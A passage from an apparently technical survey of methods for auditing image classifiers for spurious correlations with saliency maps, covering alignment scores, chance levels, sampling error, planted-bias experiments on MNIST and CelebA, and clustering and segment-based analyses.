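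Studies that compare models with human eye movements account more systematically for people's tendency to look at the centre. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes measures with a fixed chance level. One of them rescales each map to a mean of 0 and then averages it over the places where people looked most, so an unrelated map scores about 0. The paper also reports correlations before and after removing the centre tendency. Removing it lowered the upper limit set by human agreement from 0.272 to 0.237 in one task and from 0.248 to 0.203 in another, so some of the agreement between people came from this tendency.

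### Sampling error

A score also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. For the Pointing Game, where each image counts as 0 or 1, the standard error of a score p on N images is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

A score of 26.3% on 1,000 images has a standard error of √(0.263 × 0.737/1,000) = 0.0139, or about 1.4 percentage points. The score lies within two standard errors of its long-run value in about 95% of samples, so a reasonable range here is 23.5% to 29.1%. With only 100 images, the standard error would be 4.4 points. For IoU and the coverage measures, the standard error is the standard deviation of the image scores divided by √N, where N is the number of images.

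A raw score is hard to interpret without the chance level and the standard error. If the marked regions fill 25% of the image on average, a score of 26.3% is less than one standard error above chance and doesn't distinguish the maps from random ones. If they fill 5%, the same score is about 15 standard errors above chance, so the model clearly makes some use of the region, although the peak still falls elsewhere in almost three-quarters of the images.

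The formula is unreliable when the hit rate is near 0% or 100%. With no hits in 1,000 images, it gives a standard error of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

An auditor who tests two models on the same images should compare them image by image. Suppose one model scores 29% and the other 26% on 1,000 images. If the auditor treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, and the 3-point gap could easily be luck. But if the models disagree on only 90 images, with the first alone scoring a hit on 60 and the second alone on 30, comparing image by image gives a standard error of only 0.9 points, and the gap is very unlikely to be luck.

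None of this accounts for variation in training. The three smile classifiers in the previous section were copies of the same network, yet their Pointing Game scores for the mouth ranged from almost zero to 84%. More test images would make each score more precise, but they wouldn't show what a fourth copy would score.

### The survey of 195 ImageNet models

Bang and colleagues used these measures to survey 195 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. The models had between 1 million and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned a range of more than 25 percentage points. The researchers computed plain gradients for all 195 and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers, then compared the maps with the ImageNet boxes.

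IoU scores depended heavily on the saliency method, ranging from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. An IoU of 0.15 would be among the better results with gradients but among the worst with Grad-CAM. Boggust and colleagues had already noticed that methods that highlight continuous areas tend to score higher than methods that highlight scattered points.

Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but the gradient maps of the two types look different, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Bang and colleagues don't conclude from the lower scores that transformers rely more on the background.

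IoU and the Pointing Game ranked the models in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean identical orders. Bang and colleagues conclude that the two measures are interchangeable for comparing models, but that is too strong for close comparisons. If transformers score low on both measures, the difference between the two types of network alone will produce some of this correlation. The paper also gives detailed scores for four of the surveyed models and for three ImageNet models outside the survey, which come first in the table. Two of these seven models swap order depending on which measure is used.

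| Model | Saliency method | Accuracy | IoU | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| RegNetX 3.2GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.47 | 88% |
| RegNetY 1.6GF | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 89% |
| CaiT S24 | Gradients | 85% | 0.05 | 51% |
| ResNeSt-269e | Gradients | 85% | 0.07 | 45% |
| ResMLP-12 | Gradients | 78% | 0.13 | 78% |
| MobileNetV3 Small | Gradients | 63% | 0.13 | 78% |

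CaiT, a transformer, has a lower IoU than the convolutional ResNeSt but a higher Pointing Game score. The two RegNets differ by 0.10 in IoU but by only one point in the Pointing Game, so they differ mostly in how much of the box their saliency fills. ConvNeXt scores below the others on both measures. How sharply its maps peak can't explain both results, because the Pointing Game uses no cut-off.

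The survey also found that accurate models can have low alignment and that well-aligned models can be inaccurate. MobileNetV3, the small network with surprisingly high overlap in the previous section, has a Pointing Game score well above those of the two most accurate models in the table, CaiT and ResNeSt. Those two do no better than always pointing at the centre of the picture, which should score at least about 52.5%. The single brightest pixel of a noisy gradient map is probably a poor guide to what these models use, since two networks with 85% accuracy are unlikely to make as little use of the objects as these scores suggest. Their low scores would then be false alarms.

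Finally, Bang and colleagues tested whether better-aligned models adapt better to new tasks. They gave each model one labelled example from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of very small pictures, and trained only a simple classifier on top of the model's internal features. Alignment on ImageNet didn't predict accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suggest that alignment may not predict how well a model generalises, or that CIFAR-100 is too easy a test because most of its pictures show a single object. The second explanation is plausible, since relying on backgrounds does little harm when the object nearly fills the frame. A fairer test would use pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar places.

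### Comparing models fairly

Both Boggust and colleagues and Bang and colleagues advise comparing scores only when they come from the same saliency method, and Boggust and colleagues add that the cut-off must be the same too. The images and masks should also match, because they determine the chance level. Comparing different types of network is harder, because one saliency method may suit some types better than others, but giving each type its own method breaks the rule.

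Stefani and colleagues took the second approach in 2026. They compared saliency maps from a convolutional network, a transformer and a Mamba network with records of where people looked, using different saliency methods for each type of network. On chest X-rays, the Mamba network had the highest similarity score, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its correlation with the radiologist's gaze was −0.01. The team interprets this to mean that the map shows the right places to look but not how much attention each place should get.

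The Mamba network's high similarity score may show only that the saliency and gaze maps were both diffuse. An unrelated map would get a correlation of about 0, but a map with the same value at every pixel gets a similarity score of 0.69 if the gaze is spread evenly over half the picture, and 0.83 if it is spread evenly over 70%. The Mamba network was also the least accurate of the networks on this task, at 64%.

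Their results support reporting alignment and accuracy separately. They trained one transformer in full and another with most of its original parameters frozen. On the X-rays, the frozen one agreed better with the radiologist (0.65 versus 0.48) but was less accurate (73.8% versus 81.3%). Both used the same architecture and saliency method, so neither can explain the difference in alignment. The evidence for the accuracy difference is weaker, because it amounts to only eight of the 107 test images. All the gaze data for this task came from a single radiologist.

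Several recent studies use measures that don't depend on a single cut-off. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports IoU, the Pointing Game and an energy-based Pointing Game, which divides the saliency inside the marked region by the total saliency in the image. The energy-based version uses the whole map, so one stray pixel has little effect, and its chance level is again the region's share of the image. Choe and colleagues calculate saliency coverage and ground-truth coverage at every possible cut-off and combine them into one number. Either measure would be worth adding to an audit, particularly when the models' maps differ in how sharply they peak.

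Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, divide each saliency map into a grid, average the saliency in each cell and rank the cells within the image, so that only their order matters. They then compare the audited model's ranks with those of a reference model trained on data balanced for the suspected attribute. They tried this on convolutional networks and transformers. Their full method also needs a third model that predicts the suspected attribute, so somebody has to name the attribute first, but the ranking step itself doesn't require this. They also warn that averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

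For most audits, the best comparison is a reference model with the same architecture as the audited model, because this removes differences between types of network. The two models should also have the same training procedure, saliency method, cut-off and test images, and differ only in their training data. One reference model isn't enough, given how much the three smile classifiers varied. If an auditor trains five and their scores range from 20% to 60%, a score of 25% for the audited model is little cause for alarm, but a score of 1% would need explaining.

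## Two tests with a planted bias

To test whether explanation alignment can detect bias, Bang and colleagues planted two spurious correlations in training data. Since they knew which models were biased, they could check whether those models scored lower. In each test they trained one model on data with the correlation and a reference model on data without it.

### A coloured square in the corner

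For the first test, Bang and colleagues added a coloured square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every MNIST image. In one version of the dataset, the colour matched the digit, with red for every 0, orange for every 1 and so on. In the other, the colours were random. They trained a small convolutional network on each version, which took about four minutes per network. A network trained on matching colours can learn to use the digit's shape, the colour or both, while random colours carry no information about the digit.

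They computed saliency with plain gradients and scored it against the digit's strokes, using the images with matching colours. Because they knew about the square, they also scored the saliency against the square, using the images with random colours.

| Measure | Reference model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, matching colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
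| Pointing Game, digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| IoU, digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Pointing Game, square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| IoU, square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

A developer who had only images with matching colours would probably choose the biased model, since it is slightly more accurate on them. Testing on images with random colours exposes the problem, but nobody would make such images without already suspecting colour. The digit scores also expose it, and they require only the original images and the strokes.

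In this test, an auditor could have detected the bias without the reference model. The strokes of an MNIST digit usually fill 10% to 20% of the image, depending on the brightness threshold, so a random point would hit them more often than the biased model's saliency peak did. A score below chance means the peak consistently falls outside the strokes, where these images contain little that could be proper evidence.

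The peak of the reference model's gradient map missed the digit's strokes in 30.1% of images. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a gradient map should give some weight to the gaps in a digit, which the mask leaves out.

Colour decided the biased model's answer less often than the 93.7% score for the square suggests. With random colours, the model was right 46.1% of the time. If those colours come evenly from the same ten, a model that used only colour would be right 10% of the time. So in at least 36% of the images, the biased model gave the right answer even though the colour belonged to a different digit. The peak lay outside the square in only 6.3% of the same images, so in about 30% or more, the most salient pixel was in the square while the model correctly went by the strokes.

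This can happen because a gradient map leaves out the sign of each gradient, so a colour that counts heavily against the model's answer is as salient as one that counts heavily for it. The score is good evidence that the model is sensitive to the square, but doesn't measure how often the square determines the answer.

### Hair colour and smiles

The second test used CelebA portraits. According to Bang and colleagues, people with black hair in CelebA are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They made this link far stronger by choosing portraits so that smiling went with black hair, and not smiling with blond hair, at a ratio of 100 to 1 in the training set and 10 to 1 in the test set. They kept the numbers of black-haired and blond people equal. In the reference model's training set, both hair colours were equally likely to go with a smile. Both models were copies of ResNet-50,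 a standard convolutional network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

They then audited both models in two ways. For the subgroup audit, they had to name hair colour as the suspected feature, use the hair labels to divide the portraits into four groups, and measure accuracy in each. For explanation alignment, they marked the mouth, computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class, and averaged the scores over the biased test set, without using the hair labels.

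| Measure | Reference model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, biased test set | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Accuracy, the two common groups | 90.8% and 91.2% | 99.7% and 99.8% |
| Accuracy, the two rare groups | 95.0% and 92.0% | 15.0% and 47.0% |
| Pointing Game, mouth | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| IoU, mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

The common groups are smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair. The rare groups are the other two combinations, and the biased model did worse than chance on both.

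Overall accuracy also hid the problem because the common groups make up ten elevenths of the biased test set. Based on the subgroup figures, the biased model's accuracy on that set should be about 10/11 × 99.75% + 1/11 × 31%, or 93.5%, very close to the actual 93.6%. A random split would normally produce a test set as biased as the training set. On such a test set, the same calculation gives 99.1% for the biased model and 91.0% for the reference model, which would have given a developer an even stronger reason to choose the biased model.

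A model that used only hair colour would score 90.9% on the biased test set, 50% on the balanced one and 0% on the rare groups. The biased model beat all three figures, so it must also have learned something about the expression. Yet its saliency peak never fell on the mouth. It may have used the cheeks or eyes, or the mouth may have had some influence without ever being the most salient point. A Pointing Game score of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model ignores the marked region.

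The subgroup audit shows that hair colour matters and roughly how much it reduces accuracy, while the alignment score shows only that the model's main evidence isn't the mouth. Bang and colleagues point to example heatmaps that highlight hair or an eyebrow, but they don't give a score for the biased model's hair region, although they gave one for the coloured square. Their evidence that this model relies on hair therefore comes mostly from the subgroup accuracies.

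### The missing reference model

The contrast between 26.3% and 0% is convincing partly because the table has both numbers. An auditor usually has only one model, and 26.3% on its own doesn't look like a pass, because it means the reference model's peak missed the mouth in 73.7% of portraits.

Bang and colleagues suggest that in those portraits the model was using the cheeks and eyes, which are also valid evidence of a smile. Grad-CAM's coarseness probably contributed too, since a mouth is little more than one cell wide on ResNet-50's usual seven-by-seven grid.

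The 26.3% should be compared with the chance level, which depends on the size of the mouth region. Bang and colleagues don't give that size, but we can estimate it roughly. CelebA's standard portraits are 178 pixels wide and 218 high, and the corners of the mouth are typically about 35 pixels apart. A box of 35 by 20 pixels would fill 1.8% of the portrait, and a generous one of 50 by 30 would fill 3.9%. Cropping the portrait would raise these figures a little, so chance is probably between 2% and 5%, and the reference model scored at least five times that.

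The biased model's 0% is below chance, like the 4.8% in the digit test, but here it is much weaker evidence of bias. Model B, the smile classifier that relied on the nose, also scored far below chance on the mouth, even though its training data had no hair bias. Faces contain several kinds of proper evidence for a smile, whereas the digit images contained almost no proper evidence of the digit outside the strokes and the gaps between them.

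The contrast also depends on the choice of reference model. Bang and colleagues trained four smile classifiers without the hair bias. The one used as the reference model in the main test scored 26.3% on the mouth, while A, B and C scored 84.0%, 0.2% and 39.0%. The comparison is rough because the scores for A, B and C come from other test portraits and a more exact mouth outline. If B had been the reference model in the main test, the contrast would have been 0.2% against 0%, too small to report.

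The biased model scored lowest of the five, but if the bias had no effect on the score, it would still come last by chance one time in five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 reference models. Each smile classifier took about 80 minutes to train, so training 19 would take about 25 hours. That is feasible, but training 19 versions of a large commercial model would not be.

The training data is a bigger obstacle than the computing time. Bang and colleagues could train an unbiased model because they knew hair colour was the problem and had labels for it. The baseline model in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) also depends on a named and labelled attribute. An auditor who can build such a model can also run a subgroup audit, so explanation alignment loses its main advantage, which is finding biases without naming the feature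 in advance.

Retraining the audited model on its own data doesn't solve the problem, because every copy could learn the same bias. A more promising option is to compare it with models trained on data from a different source. A hospital could compare a pneumonia detector with models trained on other hospitals' scans, which don't have the same metal tokens. Those models might have other biases, and the images would differ in other ways, but a large difference in scores would still be worth investigating.

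Another option is to compare inputs instead of models. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that take both an image and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. It flags an input if these contributions are unusual compared with those in a reference set. In a version of MNIST with text added, a planted marker in the image raised the image's average share of the influence from 39.6% to 74.9%. Across its tests, the method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, without any false alarms. This works when most inputs don't contain the shortcut, so it would help much less with the coloured squares or the hair, which appear in practically every image.

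An auditor can also compare regions within a single model. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) divides the face into 19 regions and accessories and calculates the average saliency per pixel in each, so that large regions don't score higher just because of their size. If hair scored higher than the mouth, cheeks and eyes in a smile classifier, that would be suspicious even without a reference model. For B, the nose would presumably score highest, and the auditor could decide whether that was acceptable.

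Even a good set of reference models doesn't guarantee detection. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starting points. They also trained four biased models, printing the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. They flagged a model if its saliency maps differed from the reference maps more than any reference model's did, a rule that should wrongly flag about one normal model in 13. With Grad-CAM, the rule flagged one of the four biased models. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, it flagged all four.

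Denain and Steinhardt's test differs from an alignment audit in two ways. They measured how different the maps looked, without using human-marked regions, and they used 50 ordinary photographs without the printed numbers. The model couldn't rely on a number that wasn't in the photograph, so Grad-CAM had a harder task than in Bang and colleagues' tests, where the audit images contained the planted feature. But when Denain and Steinhardt checked whether Grad-CAM maps looked more unusual on images with the printed number than on images without it, the results were barely better than guessing. Both findings are reasons not to rely on one saliency method.

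### Stronger and weaker biases

A ratio of 100 to 1 is extreme, and an auditor would also want to know whether the score drops when the bias is milder. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an independent replication of the 2024 results, and it tests several strengths of bias. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and experimenters can choose how often the background matches the bird.

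Serianni and colleagues trained 20 models at each level of bias and compared the models' Grad-CAM maps with a mask outlining the bird. Their score uses no cut-off and rescales the map and the mask so that each adds up to 1. The score is 1 if the two are then identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

As the share of birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 81% to 21%. The drop in score was at least ten times the standard deviation between models, which was 0.02 to 0.03, so one reference model would have been enough. The smile classifiers varied far more, probably because there are more proper ways to recognise a smile than a bird on a pasted background. Auditors therefore can't assume that models for their own task will vary as little as the Waterbirds models did.

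The score fell by 42% and worst-group accuracy by 74%, so Serianni and colleagues are wrong to write that the fall in the score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in accuracy. The two move in the same direction, but the score doesn't measure how much the bias lowers accuracy.

On real portraits the relationship mostly disappeared. For 17 CelebA traits with a corresponding region, such as lipstick and the mouth, *Attention IoU* reports no strong correlation between the score and accuracy on the worst group, with groups defined by the trait and by sex. The lipstick classifiers had fairly high worst-group accuracy but a rather low score, because they also relied on the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, much like the classifiers of sex. Here the alignment score may have found a bias that the subgroup figures missed. The researchers left out any group with less than 1% of the test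 images, which probably excluded men wearing lipstick, the group on which a model that used sex to predict lipstick would fail most often.

An earlier experiment that varied the strength of the bias was less encouraging. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five models to tell doctors from nurses, using different proportions of men and women in the training photographs. For each model, they examined 200 Grad-CAM maps by eye and counted those that highlighted a feature linked to gender, such as the face or hair. The accuracy gap in the table is their measure of how much accuracy differed between men and women.

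| Men to women among doctors (reversed among nurses) | Accuracy gap, percentage points | Maps that highlighted gender features |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 20% |
| Equal | 2.0 | 16% |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 18% |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% |

The accuracy gap varied more than tenfold, but the share of suspicious maps hardly changed. Tong and Kagal conclude that the balanced model's 16% share is background noise, and that an auditor can't correct for it without an unbiased model. That is true, but an unbiased model wouldn't have helped much here, because with 200 maps per model, a difference of three percentage points is less than one standard error.

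It's hard to be sure why the two studies disagree. Serianni and colleagues had 20 models per level and thousands of test images, and their score accounts for how much saliency falls on the bird. Tong and Kagal had one model per level and scored each map only yes or no, which discards small shifts. The pictures matter too, because a pasted background is easy to separate from a bird, whereas a nurse's face is just above the uniform, and the models used both the face and the uniform.

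*ViG-Bias* (2024) used CelebA with the roles reversed, so hair was the proper evidence for hair colour and the face was the spurious feature. Its Grad-CAM maps overlapped the face significantly more in images where the spurious correlation didn't hold. This supports the idea that overlap scores respond to a bias in portraits, but the researchers already knew the bias and chose their cut-off by looking at maps.

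### What a blind test would add

Bang and colleagues calculated the score in both tests without using any information about the planted feature, so the claim that the method works without naming the bias is literally true. But they knew what the bias was when they designed the tests. They put the square outside the digit so that saliency maps could separate the two, and in the faces, hair is well away from the mouth. They also chose the marked regions, saliency methods and cut-offs, and used gradients for the digits but Grad-CAM for the faces. There is no sign that they adjusted any of this to get a better result. Still, an auditor who faces an unknown bias has to make the same choices without knowing which ones will reveal it.

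The tests show that a strong bias towards something outside the marked region can produce a very low score in a model whose accuracy looks excellent, but two tests are too few to show how often this happens. A method that finds only 22% of such biases would find both planted ones about one time in twenty. The evidence on false alarms is equally limited, and one of the five unbiased models, model B, probably produced one.

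In a blind test, one team would plant the biases and another would look for them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) did this for a different set of tools, using an image classifier with 16 planted triggers, which are objects or patterns that cause a particular wrong answer. The organisers kept four triggers secret and invited entrants to find them by any means. One was a spoon, which pushed the classifier towards the answer "lawn mower". But the entrants knew there were four triggers to find, whereas an auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Blinding can make a large difference. For example, in the user study in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), no explanation method led blinded participants to conclusively reject the biased models.

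Nobody seems to have published a blind test of explanation alignment itself. In a reasonable design, one team would train perhaps 40 models for the same task, half of them biased. The planted features should vary in strength and position, and some should lie inside the region a person would mark. The team would then give the models to a second team, with an ordinary test set and a description of the task. The second team would fix its marked region, saliency method, cut-off and alarm threshold, give a verdict on each model, and only then learn which models were biased.

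The unbiased models matter as much as the biased ones. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) includes both in its tests of another method for finding biases without labels. In biased MNIST models, internal features that scored above about 0.7 on the method's scale were usually linked to the planted colour. In unbiased models, no feature scored that high. An alignment audit needs the same kind of evidence for its own threshold, and a lot of it, because even with no false alarms in 20 unbiased models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

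An audit's false-alarm rate largely determines what share of its alarms are right. Suppose one model in ten is biased and an audit detects 90% of the biased ones. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 90. With a false-alarm rate of 25%, it would also flag 225 of the 900 unbiased models, so only 29% of its alarms would be right. With a rate of 5%, it would flag 45 unbiased models, and 67% of its alarms would be right.

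## From a low score to a named bias

To find out what a low-scoring model relies on instead, an auditor sorts the images and identifies what the saliency covers. The auditor then changes the suspected feature to see whether the model's answers change, and measures how much accuracy depends on that feature.

### Sorting the images

Boggust and colleagues describe eight patterns, each pairing one of four kinds of overlap between the salient and marked regions with a right or wrong answer. The examples come from an ImageNet classifier.

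| Pattern | Answer | Salient region | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | Closely matches the marked region | A trailer truck, recognised from almost the whole box |
| Sufficient subset | Right | Covers part of the marked region and little else | A tractor, recognised from its tyre |
| Sufficient context | Right | Lies outside the marked region | A snowmobile, recognised from a helmet |
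| Context dependent | Right | Covers the marked region and spreads beyond it | A streetcar, recognised from the car and its tracks |
| Confuser | Wrong | Closely matches the marked region | A moped, classified as a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | Covers part of the marked region and little else | A shopping cart with two dogs in it, classified as a whippet |
| Distractor | Wrong | Lies outside the marked region | A moped, classified as the church behind it |
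| Context confusion | Wrong | Covers the marked region and spreads beyond it | A trailer truck beside a field, classified as a harvester |

The two patterns with a close match have a high IoU. The two subset patterns have high saliency coverage and low ground-truth coverage, while context dependent and context confusion have the reverse. Boggust and colleagues define sufficient context and distractor by a low IoU. This is too loose for an audit, because a small salient patch inside a large marked region also has a low IoU. Saliency coverage close to zero is a better criterion. What counts as high or low depends on the saliency method and the cut-off.

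Most of the suspected biases are in the sufficient context group. The model classifies these images correctly even though its salient evidence lies outside the region that should decide the label, so something else in the picture must predict the label well. A helmet, for example, is a good predictor of snowmobiles, but it doesn't help when the snowmobile is parked without a rider. Developers who study only the model's mistakes never look at these images.

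The snow detector from the first section shows how much they would miss. It classifies 950 of the 1,000 animals in its test set (500 wolves and 500 huskies) correctly and 50 incorrectly. If its saliency is always on the ground, the 950 are all sufficient-context cases and the 50 are all distractor cases. Comparing the two groups narrows the search, because the huskies it classifies as wolves and the wolves it gets right have snow in common.

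Not every image in the sufficient context group is evidence of bias. The mark may be wrong. A machine learning researcher found several faulty marks in this group when using the system on a model that predicted scores for beer's appearance from reviews. People had marked the sentences about appearance, and the researcher had worked with these reviews before without noticing any faulty marks. The marked region may also be too narrow, for example if it covers only the mouth when a smile classifier uses the nose. An auditor should therefore look at a few dozen of these images, class by class, before concluding that the model is biased.

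### A dermatologist and a melanoma model

Boggust and colleagues tried the patterns with a dermatologist who wanted to know whether to trust a melanoma classifier. The model labelled photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, with an average accuracy of 82% across the two classes. The marked region was an outline of the lesion. To find the salient region, the researchers used LIME, which divides a picture into patches and estimates how much each one contributes to the model's answer. They kept the five patches that most supported that answer.

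The 30-minute session began with malignant lesions that the model had recognised from the lesion itself, and the dermatologist remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". The sufficient subset images raised some concern, because the model had ignored parts of lesions that contained signs of cancer. In the sufficient context and distractor images, the model had relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts unrelated to the disease. Some of the artefacts appeared only in benign images, so the model could use them to answer "benign", but in a clinic they could just as easily appear beside a melanoma. The dermatologist could tolerate a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

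The dermatologist reacted differently to the context dependent images, where the model had used the lesion and some of the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible pigment, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting "really subtle changes that we are not picking up". If so, the outline was too narrow, and saliency coverage was low because the model used relevant skin outside it, which an auditor might have counted against the model.

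The number of patches LIME keeps could also explain why it highlights the surrounding skin. If a small lesion fills only one or two patches and LIME keeps five, at least three must lie on the surrounding skin, however little they contribute. Nobody tested which explanation was right. One test would be to replace the surrounding skin with healthy skin from the same patient and see whether the model's answers change. If they do, the next step is to find out whether the cue also works on photographs from other clinics, and whether tissue samples show anything in that skin.

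The supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) states that explanations can teach people something new about a subject if they can trust the system. An auditor doesn't yet know whether to trust the system, so an interesting cue needs the same tests as a suspicious one.

The session is good evidence that a specialist can reach a verdict quickly with sorted images. But it involved only one person and one model, with no comparison session using unsorted images. Nobody removed the artefacts to check whether they changed the model's answers.

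### Adding up the saliency by part

Once the auditor has a group of suspect images, the next step is to find out what the saliency covers. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, do this with Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation model outlines and names the parts of each picture, such as "mane" or "hooves", and the table lists the average saliency of each part:

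mean saliency of a part = total saliency of its pixels / number of its pixels

The parts can then be ranked within each image and compared across the dataset. Because the table lists parts by name, a watermark counts as the same part whichever corner it is in.

Dividing total saliency by the number of pixels can hide the importance of a large background. Suppose snow covers 30,000 pixels with a total saliency of 60, and the muzzle covers 500 pixels with a total of 5. The muzzle's mean is 0.01 and the snow's is 0.002, so the muzzle ranks higher even though the snow has 12 times as much total saliency. The tables also record totals, and an auditor should look at both the mean and the total.

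Hinns and Martens average a part's saliency either over the images that contain it or over all images, counting zero where it is missing. If a watermark appears in 5% of images, with a mean saliency of 0.02 in those images, the first average is 0.02 and the second is 0.001. The first average is better for finding a rare cue, and the second is better for judging how much the cue matters overall.

To test the tables, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark once it was in 15% of the zebra training images. Accuracy was much less sensitive. When 25% of the zebra training images had watermarks, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test images with and without them, though the gap grew to 50 points at higher shares.

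The result is a weaker test of finding unknown biases because the experimenters gave the segmentation model a list of 12 parts, on which they had replaced "neck" with "watermark". Letting the segmentation model choose the parts itself, which it can also do, would be a fairer test. With a fixed list, the table leaves out saliency on anything unlisted. An auditor can guard against this by adding a row for the remaining saliency and looking at the pictures if that row has a large total.

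A second test used photographs of people doing things in typical places, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater. Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of less typical places. For all three actions they show, the person influenced the second network more than the first. But the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables, so even the less biased network relied heavily on the surroundings.

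### Grouping similar maps

Clustering can be done without naming possible biased features in advance. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar saliency maps. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language.

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
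2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Calculate how similar each map is to the others. A common formula is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two maps and σ is a setting. Identical maps score 1, maps at distance σ score 0.61, and maps at distance 3σ score 0.01.
4. Treat the maps as a network with the similarities as links, and look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The mathematics of this step, called spectral clustering, also yields a series of numbers, the eigenvalues, and a large jump between two of them suggests how many distinct groups there are.
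5. Look at some images from each group and work out what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC and an older type of image classifier. They found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from, which was in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used this collection for years without noticing the problem, and accuracy scores did not reveal it. The classifier's average precision on horses, a standard measure of detection, was 80.5%, against 81.6% for a neural network that did not rely on the tag.

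The neural network had a different problem. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Clustering revealed a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised partly by this padding. The same researchers had missed the problem earlier, when they examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Nobody had planted the padding cue or suspected it, which is a strong point in favour of clustering.

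The source tag formed two groups because it sits in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark whose position varies more could be scattered over many groups, each too small to notice. Clustering also takes a lot of human work. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to collections as large as ImageNet partly to reduce this work, but a person still has to decide whether each group reflects a legitimate strategy.

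The most thorough independent test is less encouraging. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used clustering to label which images contained a known biasing feature. Their datasets were small, most with 1,000 images and only ten in each rare group. When the feature was the brightness of a plain background, the labels were almost perfect. When it was the opacity of a watermark on CelebA portraits, clustering put 30 images in one of the rare groups, but only six belonged there. They couldn't get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions.

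Standard clustering algorithms almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a two-dimensional plot of the maps. They also knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results. The test is stricter than an audit requires, because labelling every image correctly is harder than noticing that a cue exists. Still, the absence of a suspicious group doesn't show that a model is unbiased. Clustering only the sufficient context images might help. A cue in 20 of 1,000 images is easy to overlook, but if sorting leaves 100 images including those 20, the cue is in a fifth of them.

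### A black bar on tissue images

One of Delzer and Bender's failures revealed a cue they hadn't planned. They used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of healthy tissue and tissue with breast cancer, and selected images from two hospitals so that nearly all the healthy tissue came from one and nearly all the cancer from the other. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple, and the researchers expected the saliency maps to separate according to this colour difference.

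Instead, the clustering picked out a small set of images with a black bar across part of the picture. The bar appeared only in images from the first hospital and, in this sample, only on healthy tissue, so a model could treat it as a sign of health although it has nothing to do with the patient. The bar was also so conspicuous that the researchers missed the colour difference.

They didn't follow this up because they had no labels for the bar and it was outside the scope of their study. The maps helped them find a real flaw in the data, but it is uncertain whether the bar affected the model's answers. Similarly, with portraits in which sex was the planted cue for blond hair, the maps often grouped by background colour instead.

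### Asking a vision-language model

A person still has to look at the groups and decide what is wrong with them. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model for much of this work. An expert writes a short description of how to recognise each class, and the vision-language model compares every saliency map with that description.

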